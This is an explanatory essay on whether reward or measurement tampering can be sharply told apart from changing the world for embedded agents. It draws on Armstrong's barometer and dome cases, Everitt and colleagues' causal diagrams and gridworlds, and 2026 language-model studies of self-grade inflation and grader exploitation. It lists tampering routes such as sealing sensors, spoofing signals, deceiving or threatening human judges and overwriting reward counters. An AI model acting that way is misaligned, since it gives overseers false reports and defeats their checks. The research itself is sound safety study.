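# Is there a well-defined boundary between changing the world and changing the measurement for embedded agents?

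## What the distinction is and why it is in doubt

An artificial agent that works to raise a score can improve the thing the score measures, or it can interfere with the measurement. AI safety researchers call such interference reward tampering or measurement tampering. An older and looser name is wireheading, after James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button for stimulation and neglected food and sleep. The distinction seems clear when the agent can't reach the measuring equipment, but less so when the sensors, the records, the human judges and the agent itself are all physical parts of one environment. Every action is then a change to the world, and researchers disagree about whether there is a principled way to say which changes are changes to the measurement.

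*Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a good test case, in which an AI controls the weather and is rewarded for increasing air pressure. If barometers measure the pressure and the reward depends on their readings, a chain of physical parts connects the air to the reward, and the agent can act on every part.

### From the atmosphere to the reward counter

The chain begins with the atmosphere. *Measurement of Atmospheric Pressure*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, defines the pressure on a surface as the force per unit area from the weight of the column of air above it, up to the outer limit of the atmosphere. An agent can raise this pressure by adding gas. Armstrong imagines an agent that does this by filling the sky with carbon dioxide, although nobody asked it to.

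A barometer responds to the pressure of the air around it, or of any space connected to it by a tube, which may differ from the pressure outdoors. Strong, gusty wind can shift the pressure in a room by 2 or 3 hectopascals, and air conditioning can hold a room at a different pressure from the street. WMO recommends a static head, a fitting that connects the instrument to the open air. The agent could instead close each barometer off from the open air with a small dome and pump air into it.

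The agent can also tamper with the instrument itself. An aneroid barometer contains a sealed metal capsule that flexes as the pressure on it changes, and other parts convert the flexing into a reading. The agent can squeeze the capsule. In some electronic types, a microprocessor calculates the pressure using stored calibration values, which the agent can edit. The agent can also put a false signal on the wire from the instrument to the data logger, or rewrite the file where the logger stores the readings. If a person reads the file and decides what reward to give, the agent can deceive or threaten that person. Finally, the agent can overwrite the reward counter, which is a number in a computer's memory.

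Armstrong calls overwriting the counter, altering the wire, threatening the humans, resetting the barometers and building the small domes "clearly wireheading", but he does not consider the carbon dioxide case clearly wireheading. That puts the line between the first link and the second. Yet a barometer under a dome works perfectly, and the air in the dome really is at high pressure. Physically, the agent does the same sort of thing in the dome and carbon dioxide cases, since it moves gas in both. The cases differ in how the gas relates to what somebody wanted to know.

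The *target* is the feature of the world that the designer wants to measure, here atmospheric pressure. The *measurement channel* is the chain of physical parts that carries information from the target to a recorded reading or reward. The *reward* is the number the agent works to maximise. It is a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for another that the designer cares about. The *reward process* is everything that produces the reward: sensors, stored values, human judges, and the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number. The term comes from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which also counts the user's means of updating the reward function as part of the process. The paper separates the *observed reward*, which the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, which it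 would receive if the process worked as the designer meant.

An agent can collect unintended reward without altering the process that produces the reading. This is usually called *gaming*, and the carbon dioxide case is an example. *Tampering* means raising a reading by altering that process. Everitt and colleagues refer to "inappropriate" influence on the process, and much of the dispute is about what definition should replace the word "inappropriate".

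### What hangs on it

If tampering with a measurement is a distinct kind of failure, engineers can define it, test for it and guard against it separately from other ways a proxy can fail. If it differs from those failures only in degree, a safeguard around the sensors enforces a boundary that the designer chose for convenience.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, take the first view. They argue that a badly specified reward should be specified better, whereas tampering should be prevented by a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. In their argument about incentives, rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action is always available and always yields 1, and honest work yields at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, the highest possible total is 1/(1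 − γ), which an agent gets by manipulating at every step. An agent that starts with a step of honest work gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − *r* however patient the agent is.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own answers. When Llama's own grade set its reward on a summarising task, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. On the same task, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

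Other work reports the same tendency. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a learner solved a small puzzle in 20 of 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 when it had an extra action that acted directly on its reward signal. Some of the agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026) acted on the platform that ran them instead of on the task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats this kind of interference as a separate subject for auditing. A self-improving agent can alter its own harness, which is the code that runs its language model, gives it tools and scores its work. The agent keeps these changes from one round to the next, so the damage can accumulate.

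The boundary was easy to find in the two training experiments because the experimenters had built it in. The grade was a separate output from the answer, and the shortcut was a separate action with its own button. An agent dealing with real instruments, such as barometers, does not have its options separated in advance this way.

### Alexei and Emmy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, also stipulates a boundary. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent observes a state Sₜ at each time step and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. It tries to maximise the expected value of the sum Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, where γ again sets how much later rewards count. A fixed rule generates the rewards. By convention, this rule lies outside the agent because it defines the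 task, even if the hardware that computes it is inside a robot's body. Modelled this way, the pressure agent can change the weather and collect its reward, but none of its actions can affect the channel through which the reward arrives.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one. It holds in a simulator because a programmer makes it hold. Kumar's team, at DeepMind, built a simulator without it. REALab has no reward channel, but it can store the current reward as the distance between two blocks in a simulated room. The agent's task is to collect apples in the room, but it can also push the blocks. Pushing one block falsifies the reading until the next update puts that block back. Pushing the other falsifies every later reading as well, because the updates still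 assume its original position. Even with this simple setup, Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is hard to define precisely, although intuitions about particular cases are clear.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He does not exist in the game, never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her choices are facts about that environment. She is smaller than it, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head.

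Alexei's counterpart in theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a "Cartesian dualist" that deals with its environment from the outside, and they also use the video game comparison. Agents like Emmy are *embedded*. Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the environment's. The last property casts the most doubt on the distinction, because an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings can affect its own sensors, memory and evaluators. Emmy may therefore be able to change her score by tampering with whatever records it, which Alexei cannot do.

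Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. Demski and Garrabrant expect AIXI to try to seize the button, since controlling it yields more reward than working out what the programmers want. (Placing the agent's mind outside the world doesn't prevent this if the button is inside it.) They are unsure how to classify this behaviour under Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. They distinguish four ways this happens: the proxy is noisy, hard optimisation leaves the range where the proxy worked, intervention breaks a correlation that was not causal in the right way, or another agent manipulates the proxy. Seizing the button might be an example of the second or third, they write, or it might be a fifth type "or something all its own".

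Theorists have tried to formalize Emmy, with mixed results. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that explains its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They prove that its predictions can fail even in an environment that only echoes its actions back, if an adversary picks the actions. A standard mathematical correction fixes this for deterministic environments. The most thoroughly embedded model they discuss, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, treats the agent as just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. But it does illustrate the difficulty of separating the measurement from the world, since a sensor on such a tape is another run of bits with nothing to mark it as a sensor.

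### Four senses of "well defined"

The question of whether the boundary is well defined combines at least four questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

A boundary is *sharp* if it has no borderline cases. Suppose the pressure agent turns up the ventilation in the building where the barometer hangs. The barometer accurately measures real air that people in the building breathe, but the column of air over the station is no heavier. One could call this a small change to the world or a large act of tampering. Armstrong, who raises a similar problem with domes that grow until they merge, accepts that no definition of wireheading will be sharp. That may not matter much, since many useful concepts have borderline cases.

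Dependence on a point of view is a more serious problem for a boundary than blur. A boundary is *objective* if it holds whatever anyone's goals are and however anyone describes the situation. Barometer calibration casts doubt on whether this boundary is objective. WMO asks for calibrations in both ascending and descending steps of pressure, and a technician can produce the steps by pumping air into a chamber around the barometer. The pumping is part of the job for an agent doing the technician's work, but it is tampering for an agent whose target is the atmosphere. A similar doubt arises about where an agent stops and its environment starts. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) points out that this line may be drawn in many places, and that for many learning algorithms the choice is subjective and has no effect on what the algorithm does.

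A boundary is *detectable* if an observer can tell which side of it a case falls on. Some weather stations run three independent barometers so that each can be checked against the others. If an agent put one large pressurized dome over all three, they would still agree, and an observer who had only the log would see what looked like a day of high pressure. There could be a sharp, objective fact about whether the agent tampered, but the observer would have no way to discover it.

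Last, a boundary is *learnable* if the agent can acquire it from its rewards or other experience. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent with two models of the world. In one, its reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are with its behaviour. As long as the operators enter honest numbers, both models fit the rewards equally well. The models predict different rewards only if something interferes with the entry of the numbers, so an ordinary Bayesian agent, which revises the probability of each model as evidence comes in, would gain by interfering to find out which model is right.

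## The view that a causal model of the measuring process fixes the boundary

One response is that the boundary seems vague only because nobody has written down how the reward is produced. On this view, a designer should draw a causal model of the process that turns facts about the world into reward, and state how each part should behave. The designer can then define tampering in terms of the model. Everitt and colleagues make the fullest case for this in the 2021 version of their paper, where they replace the word "inappropriate" with conditions on particular variables and use the model to work out which parts of the process an agent has reason to affect.

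### Causal influence diagrams

Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which nodes stand for variables. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are the quantities it tries to maximise, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow means that the variable at its tail may directly affect the variable at its head. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the tail when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can cause itself.

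The drawing shows only the structure. Each round or diamond node also has a probability distribution that specifies how it depends on the nodes with arrows into it. The agent chooses the distributions for the square nodes, and these make up its policy.

In a diagram of the Markov decision process, the agent sees the state S₁ and picks the action A₁. S₁ and A₁ both have arrows to the next state, S₂, which has an arrow to the reward R₂. The agent then sees S₂ and picks A₂, and so on to the end of the episode.

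Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to look for instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. So influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no reason to influence the variable, however capable it becomes. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but a path isn't enough to establish one. For example, an agent would gain nothing by altering a reward function that already gave every state the top score.

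### The reward function as a variable

A standard decision process has one fixed reward function. Everitt and colleagues instead write the observed reward as R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and the reward parameter Θᴿₜ represents the reward function running at that time. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θᴿ∗), where Θᴿ∗ represents the reward function the designer meant. Both rewards are computed from the same state, so they can differ only if the running function differs from the intended one.

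Designers often want a user to be able to correct the reward function, so the definition of tampering allows some influence on Θᴿₜ. The designer expects the running function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. Typically, these include that the agent doesn't interfere with the program's source code or the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

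A small gridworld shows how this works. The agent can push one diamond and two rocks around a grid, and the user wants the diamond in a goal area and the rocks kept out. Two tiles in the grid hold the reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks. At each time step the observed reward is

(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. The values start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds don't. If the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, the user sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1, as intended. The designer requires that the agent not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

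The agent has at least three options worth comparing:

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, then delivers two rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond parameter, then delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

With both parameters at +1, delivering one diamond and two rocks gives an observed reward of 1 + 2 = 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard optimal agent will set both parameters to +1 and collect everything.

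Two causal paths connect the agent's first action to its next reward. In A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent moves objects, and the reward depends on where they end up. In A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂, the agent changes how much reward the objects give. The designer wants the agent to use the path through the state, because the user benefits from the state and rarely benefits directly from the value of a parameter.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter about an earlier version of the paper, reports an experiment on a similar grid. A standard learning agent quickly found the path through the reward parameter. It collected more observed reward than an agent designed to judge its plans by the current reward function, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

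The arrow to Θᴿ₂ does not by itself identify tampering, because the agent causes the parameters to change along that arrow both when it visits the user and when it steps on a parameter tile. The designer's conditions make the first a correction and the second tampering. Under the same conditions, the agent in the table that avoids the user and delivers two rocks is also tampering. It never touches a parameter, but it avoids a correction that the designer was counting on. If the designer had not been counting on one, the same behaviour would be ordinary exploitation of a bad reward function.

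### What the reward function sees

So far the reward function has had direct access to the state. A real one works from sensor data such as a camera image, which gives the agent another way to interfere. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼₜ describes how task-relevant features of the world appear in the data. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes Θᴼₜ outside the range the designer intended. In one of their examples, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

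In a second gridworld example, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake travels with the agent like a small picture taped to its camera lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, leaving the real diamond where it was.

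This definition works well for the agent that controls the weather. Suppose the feature that matters is the pressure of the open atmosphere. Releasing carbon dioxide raises that pressure and leaves its relation to the barometer reading intact, so it is not tampering. Sealing a dome over the barometer breaks the relation, because a change in the atmosphere would no longer move the reading. The air in the dome really is at high pressure, but it is not the feature that matters. Squeezing the capsule or falsifying the signal on the wire also changes the relation. Overwriting the reward counter counts as tampering with the reward function, which covers the program's output as well as its code. The model thus yields the same boundary as Armstrong's, along with a reason for it.

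### Tampering and gaming

Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from reward tampering but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", which looks like a contradiction.

The two statements are compatible if they are about different objects. The agent with the fake diamonds leaves the reward function alone, and the program correctly counts the diamonds in the image it receives, so the agent is gaming the program. But the reward process also includes the camera, and the agent has altered what the camera delivers, so it is tampering with the process as a whole. If gaming means getting unintended reward from a process the agent has left unaltered, using fake diamonds is not gaming.

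A further, practical reason to group input tampering with gaming is that a better reward function could in principle prevent both. In the second gridworld, a function with access to the agent's whole history could reward the agent only if it took one step up and one to the right, pushing the real diamond into the goal area, and then stopped. Everitt and colleagues admit that this wouldn't be useful, because a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. When an agent replaces its reward function, however, a better original function wouldn't help even in principle, because it can't punish anything once the new one is running. This complicates Africa and Ting's advice to fix bad rewards by specifying them better and to prevent tampering by other means, since input tampering could be a candidate for either treatment.

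*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) also uses causal diagrams but draws the line more simply. It starts from AIXI, whose actions affect only the state of its environment, then adds arrows from the agent's actions to the reward signal, the reward function, the observation and the observation function. For an agent that earns reward for its beliefs, it also adds arrows to the beliefs and the rule that updates them. An agent that acts on any of these nodes, rather than only on the state, is wireheading.

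They tested several of these cases with an approximation of AIXI in gridworlds between 7 and 20 cells wide. Each world contained a blue tile that corrupted one node, for instance by replacing the reward with a number around 10¹⁶. The agents sometimes failed to use the tile, but they used it consistently when they could plan far enough ahead.

This rule doesn't need a list of the designer's conditions, but Majha and colleagues accept that it may wrongly count some cases as wireheading when the agent is correcting a human mistake, such as a poor observation function. For example, it might count an agent wiping dirt off its own lens as wireheading. The definition from Everitt and colleagues can let the agent clean its lens, but only because the designer has said which changes are acceptable.

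Majha and colleagues also conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two kinds of misalignment between an agent's goals and its designer's. This is doubtful as a general claim. Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast reward hacking with misgeneralisation in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023). A system that misgeneralises learns the wrong lesson from feedback that may have been correct. It might pursue a goal that its reward never favoured, without exploiting a flaw in the reward or interfering with it. The conjecture is more plausible for agents like AIXI, which maximise reward by construction.

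A gap between observed and intended reward does not show which kind of failure has occurred. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, and recorded both rewards. In one environment the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also stand on a tile that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in intended reward, which Çağatan and Zhao call consistent with exploiting the observation channel. In another environment, a supervisor who is sometimes absent punishes agents for taking a hazardous shortcut. There the same model averaged 28.09 and 13.39, a wider gap, although it had altered nothing in the reward process. To tell that one gap may involve tampering and the other does not, a reader has to know how each environment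 produces its reward. (The prompts did not state the goal, so some of the failures may reflect confusion about the task.)

### What the model leaves to the designer

The most important concession from Everitt and colleagues is that reward-function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process). Someone first has to interpret part of the environment as a reward function.

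The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows why. Suppose we treat the two parameter tiles as ordinary parts of the state, like the rocks. The reward is then a fixed function of the state, calculated by multiplying each count by the number on its tile and adding the results. An agent that steps on a tile and delivers everything reaches a state worth 3, as a reward-maximising agent should. We have changed only the labels, not the grid, the moves or the rewards. So we could not learn from any amount of data about how the grid behaves that two of its tiles are a reward function.

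The blog post's version of the grid borrows from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change some of the rules by pushing the words in the level that describe them. Players solve the puzzle this way, but an agent that makes the same kind of move on the grid is tampering.

This is harder to avoid outside a toy environment. Everitt and colleagues suggest that for an agent in the real world, the state could be the state of the entire universe as physics describes it. But the computer that runs the reward function is part of the universe. To get separate nodes for Sₜ and Θᴿₜ, the designer has to take some memory cells out of the state and give them their own node, although nothing in the physics distinguishes those cells from the rest of the state.

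The definition of input tampering needs a similar qualification. If the reward function takes its input from the agent's camera, turning the agent's head changes that input, and Everitt and colleagues count this as acceptable variation. Holding a picture in front of the camera is tampering. But the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the image and the full state of the world hasn't changed. They conclude that the definition must refer only to task-relevant features, such as where the diamonds are. In a footnote they define the relation, "somewhat loosely", by how intervening on such a feature would affect the input.

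The designer has to supply an intended range as well as a list of features. Suppose someone moves a diamond to test whether the image depends on it. The image stays the same if a picture covers the lens, but it also stays the same if the agent is looking the other way. The intended range distinguishes these cases because it permits looking away and forbids the picture. If the designer forgot to mention pictures, the model would allow them.

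A different problem is the assumption that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. In the diagram, no arrow runs from Θᴿₜ to the next state. Everitt and colleagues need this assumption for their results about agents that lack an incentive to tamper, but it is hard to meet when the reward function is stored in physical memory that technicians and other programs may be able to read. They give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. If the others respond, the path to reward is A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → S₃ → R₃, which goes through the reward function and then through the world. The agent has changed the measurement in order to change the world, so a scheme that sorts paths into one kind or the other can't classify this one. The definition of tampering still applies, since the agent either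 broke a condition or didn't. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions often won't hold in full, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

They also assume well-defined action and observation channels, which Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent lacks. Majha and colleagues list the assumption of objective channels as a limitation of their approach. Unlike AIXI, the agents in these models can reach their reward functions and sensors, but the diagram still starts with a square node that separates the agent's choices from everything else. Majha and colleagues' term "partially embedded" fits these agents well.

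A completed model can still make the boundary sharp. Ventilation that changes the air pressure inside a building was a borderline case, but a designer could allow indoor readings to differ from the outdoor pressure by up to 3 hectopascals and count anything more as tampering. An observer who can inspect every variable, such as an experimenter in a gridworld, can also detect the boundary. The keeper of a weather log can't detect it, because the log records readings but not Θᴼₜ.

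The model does not make the boundary learnable. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues say that the designer has to specify this relation for an agent that tries to infer the intended reward directly. The view also makes the boundary only partly objective. Whether a dome stops a barometer from responding to the atmosphere is a causal fact independent of anyone's wishes, but whether the barometer was supposed to respond to the atmosphere is not.

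### Choosing the variables

Defenders of the view could reply that the choice of model is not arbitrary, since some models of a system are wrong. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues (2022) support this reply with a way to test causal diagrams by experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

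Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it changes its choice, which is evidence that the choice is a decision. A rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe became wider. They turn tests like these into algorithms and prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithms recover the correct diagram, including which variables are decisions and which are the agent's goals.

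However, the algorithms start from a given set of variables. Kenton and colleagues say that whether something is a decision, a goal or neither is meaningful only relative to that set. If the modeller leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the algorithms will label that variable's immediate causes as the goal. In an example from Ward and colleagues, retraining a neural network on different feedback changes its internal workings but not how its behaviour follows from them. If the model includes both, only the internal workings can be the decision, but if it leaves them out, the behaviour would be the decision instead.

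This later work also weakens some conclusions drawn from diagrams. Everitt and other co-authors had argued that a content recommender would have no incentive to shift its users' opinions if it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the designers fitted the model to past clicks, then a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and the system's policy would adapt. The original diagram is the same whether or not the model was fitted this way. They write that the example "casts doubt" on this way of analysing incentives and on its applications, including the reward-tampering paper. They propose relying on a diagram only if the rules governing its non-decision variables don't respond to one another. A reward function trained on human feedback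 may well fail that test, because the way it scores a state depends on how people respond to what they see. This criticism applies to claims that an agent has no incentive to tamper, not to the definition of tampering.

Kenton and colleagues also offer advice on choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and its possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping. The modeller should choose the level of detail with care, since this can affect whether the algorithms find an agent at all. Variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. This last requirement conflicts with the suggestion that the state could be the whole universe. A complete description of the universe includes the contents of the reward computer's memory, so it would leave only one possible value for Θᴿₜ. The modeller has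 to define a smaller state that excludes the reward function.

The advice excludes many bad models but doesn't determine which good one to use. Its first principle is that variables should represent aspects of the environment "that we are concerned with". In the barometer calibration case, a forecaster who followed this principle would include atmospheric pressure, and a technician would include the pressure in the chamber. Both could draw correct diagrams and confirm every arrow by experiment, and they would still disagree about whether pumping air into the chamber was tampering.

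## The view that the boundary depends on the designer's goal

The forecaster and the technician disagree because they want to know different things. On a more radical view, the physical facts never settle such a case, because an action counts as tampering only relative to somebody's goal. Stuart Armstrong (2019) wrote in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that "there is no natural category" of wireheading, only wireheading relative to some goal. Later that year he offered a definition of wireheading that includes the goal.

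### The button and the inspector

Armstrong imagines an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a certain person presses a button. The designers have invited this person to help test the AI by pressing the button if the AI seems to behave well. The AI tricks the person into pressing the button. This looks like an obvious case of wireheading, since the designers wanted good behaviour and were using the button only as a sign of it.

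Now suppose that the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the inspector to press the button and go away. The AI runs the same software and plays the same trick. This time the designers wanted the button press itself, so Armstrong says that the AI is being efficient and is not wireheading.

The AI, the button and the trick are identical in the two cases. Someone who examined them in complete detail but knew nothing about the designers' aims could not tell which case it was.

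The inspector presumably has a goal as well, which is to find out whether the AI behaves well. Relative to that goal, the AI has tampered with a measurement. Relative to the designers' goal, it hasn't. Both verdicts can be correct, in the way that a town can be north of one city and south of another. (Armstrong's verdict doesn't excuse the trick either. Deceiving an inspector may be wrong whatever we call it.)

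One reader of Armstrong's post suggested a definition that doesn't mention a goal. Under this definition, an AI is wireheading if it modifies itself to gain direct access to its reward function and sets the reward to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world can affect it any more. Armstrong answered that this needs the extra assumption that people don't want the maximum setting, because "the reward function is part of the world, just as the AI is." For example, an engineer checking whether a reward counter overflows might want an agent to drive it to its limit.

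Another reader, Gordon Seidoh Worley, compared wireheading to heroin addiction, arguing that users may feel they are getting what they want, and that their behaviour looks like wireheading only to someone who judges it by another standard, such as evolutionary fitness. Armstrong mostly agreed, but noted that addicts sometimes prefer not to have the drug. He gave the example of following the news himself when he didn't want to before, during or after. So the standard by which something counts as wireheading can be the person's own, rather than an outside observer's.

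Developers of language models now create versions of the inspector case on purpose. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that describe some ways to exploit a grading script and then differ in what they add. One tells the model that its only goal is to get its solution past the script, with the task description "serving merely as a guide". Another asks the model to exploit the script whenever it can, because the developers want to find weaknesses in their training environments. A third calls such exploits undesirable. A program that exploits the script would be a success under either of the first two prompts and a failure under the third.

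The stated goal can also affect what a model learns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models which learned to exploit their rewards became more misaligned in other tests, but much less so if their training prompts presented the exploits as aligned behaviour. The models trained with those prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit anything. This suggests that the goal is more than a label that observers attach afterwards, though it doesn't settle how to define tampering.

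Armstrong therefore suspects that a designer cannot write a value-neutral rule against wireheading and add it to any AI, whatever its purpose. He thinks the same is true of attempts to limit an AI's side effects or to keep it open to correction. In his view, all of these require at least a partial specification of what people value. A partial specification may be enough, though. To rule out small domes, the designer of the pressure agent has to say that the open air matters and the air next to the barometer doesn't, but need not say why anyone wants higher pressure.

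### A definition with the goal written in

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong looks for a definition between two kinds that he finds unsatisfactory. The first kind stipulates a causal diagram and counts a particular violation of it as wireheading, such as changing the measured value while the quantity itself stays the same. He accepts this approach but says it doesn't cover every example. The second kind counts any exploitation of a gap between an agent's true utility and the substitute it calculates from its model of the world. He finds this too broad because it includes nearly every failure that falls under Goodhart's law. It could even include the carbon dioxide case if the agent's model left out which gases the air contains.

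His own definition starts from a goal G, which may be implicit. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel that somebody meant as a measure of G, and the channel then stops measuring G. To identify the channel, one looks at the whole situation and asks whether some part of it is usefully described as a narrow measurement channel, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

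Armstrong counts several things as narrow channels: the reward counter, its wire, the statements of the people who decide what signal to send, the barometers, and the air immediately around the barometers. Each is far smaller than the atmosphere, and after the agent's manipulation none of them still carries information about the atmosphere.

Carbon dioxide is different because the agent has to change the whole atmosphere. Armstrong supposes that the real goal was something like higher pressure so that people would enjoy better weather. The agent fails at that, but it does so by making an enormous change to the world, on the same scale as the goal.

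If "instead of moving towards G" is read literally, an agent that adds a little air to the atmosphere and also squeezes every barometer is not wireheading, because it does move towards G. It seems better to apply the definition to each action separately, so that squeezing the barometers counts as wireheading whatever else the agent does.

### Domes that grow

Armstrong uses the domes to show that his definition must have borderline cases. If the agent put a single dome around the planet and pumped in extra air, that would obviously not be wireheading, since it would really raise the air pressure everywhere. Putting small domes around the barometers obviously is wireheading. But the small domes can be widened gradually until they merge and cover the planet. It is hard to believe that widening them by one centimetre could change whether they count as wireheading, yet enough of these steps lead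 from the small domes to the single dome.

Suppose the target is the average surface pressure of the whole planet, and the domes enclose every barometer and cover a fraction *f* of the surface. The agent pumps in gas from a source other than the open air, raising the pressure inside by Δ. The readings then rise by Δ, but the true average rises by only *f*Δ, so (1 − *f*)Δ of the apparent improvement is false. Nearly all of the improvement is false when the domes are tiny, half is false when they cover half the planet, and none is false when one dome covers everything.

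The error in the readings can have an exact size even though tampering has no exact threshold. An engineer who needed a sharp line could set one, for example by forbidding any action that makes more than a tenth of the improvement in the readings false.

However, the value of *f* depends on the designer's goal. If the designer cares about the pressure where people live, then *f* should be the fraction of people under the domes. Domes over every town would make *f* close to 1 while leaving most of the planet uncovered, so they would be mostly good work for this designer but mostly tampering for one who cares about pressure across the whole planet.

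A commenter on Armstrong's second post replied that the growing domes do not create a paradox, because an agent's best plan depends on its goal and can change abruptly when the goal changes slightly. An agent that maximises barometer readings will build small domes, and one that maximises global pressure will build a single large dome. The commenter thought that no reasonably simple goal in between would lead to medium-sized domes. Another comment on the post gives a similar example, in which an agent that wants high pressure near all barometers destroys all but one and drops that one into the core of Jupiter.

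The reply is right about some agents. Imagine one that gives weight *w* to the readings and 1 − *w* to the true average, and suppose that covering the planet would cost *c*, with smaller domes costing proportionally less. Its payoff is

*w*Δ + (1 − *w*)*f*Δ − *cf*.

If (1 − *w*)Δ is less than *c*, every extra bit of dome is a loss, so the agent builds the smallest domes that will hold a barometer. If it is greater, every extra bit is a gain, so the agent covers the planet. A slight change in *w* can switch the agent from one plan to the other, with no medium-sized domes in between.

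But this jump depends on the assumption about cost. If each stretch of dome costs more than the last, so that the total cost is *cf*², the best choice is *f* = (1 − *w*)Δ/2*c*, up to a maximum of 1. The best *f* then changes smoothly with *w*. When *w* is one half and *c* is half of Δ, the agent covers half the planet. Its goal is no more complicated than before, and rising costs are common.

Even where the reply works, it shows only that agents will seldom build domes of doubtful size, and it leaves open whether such a dome would be tampering. These borderline cases still exist, so the boundary isn't sharp, though an engineer may be satisfied with a definition under which they hardly ever come up.

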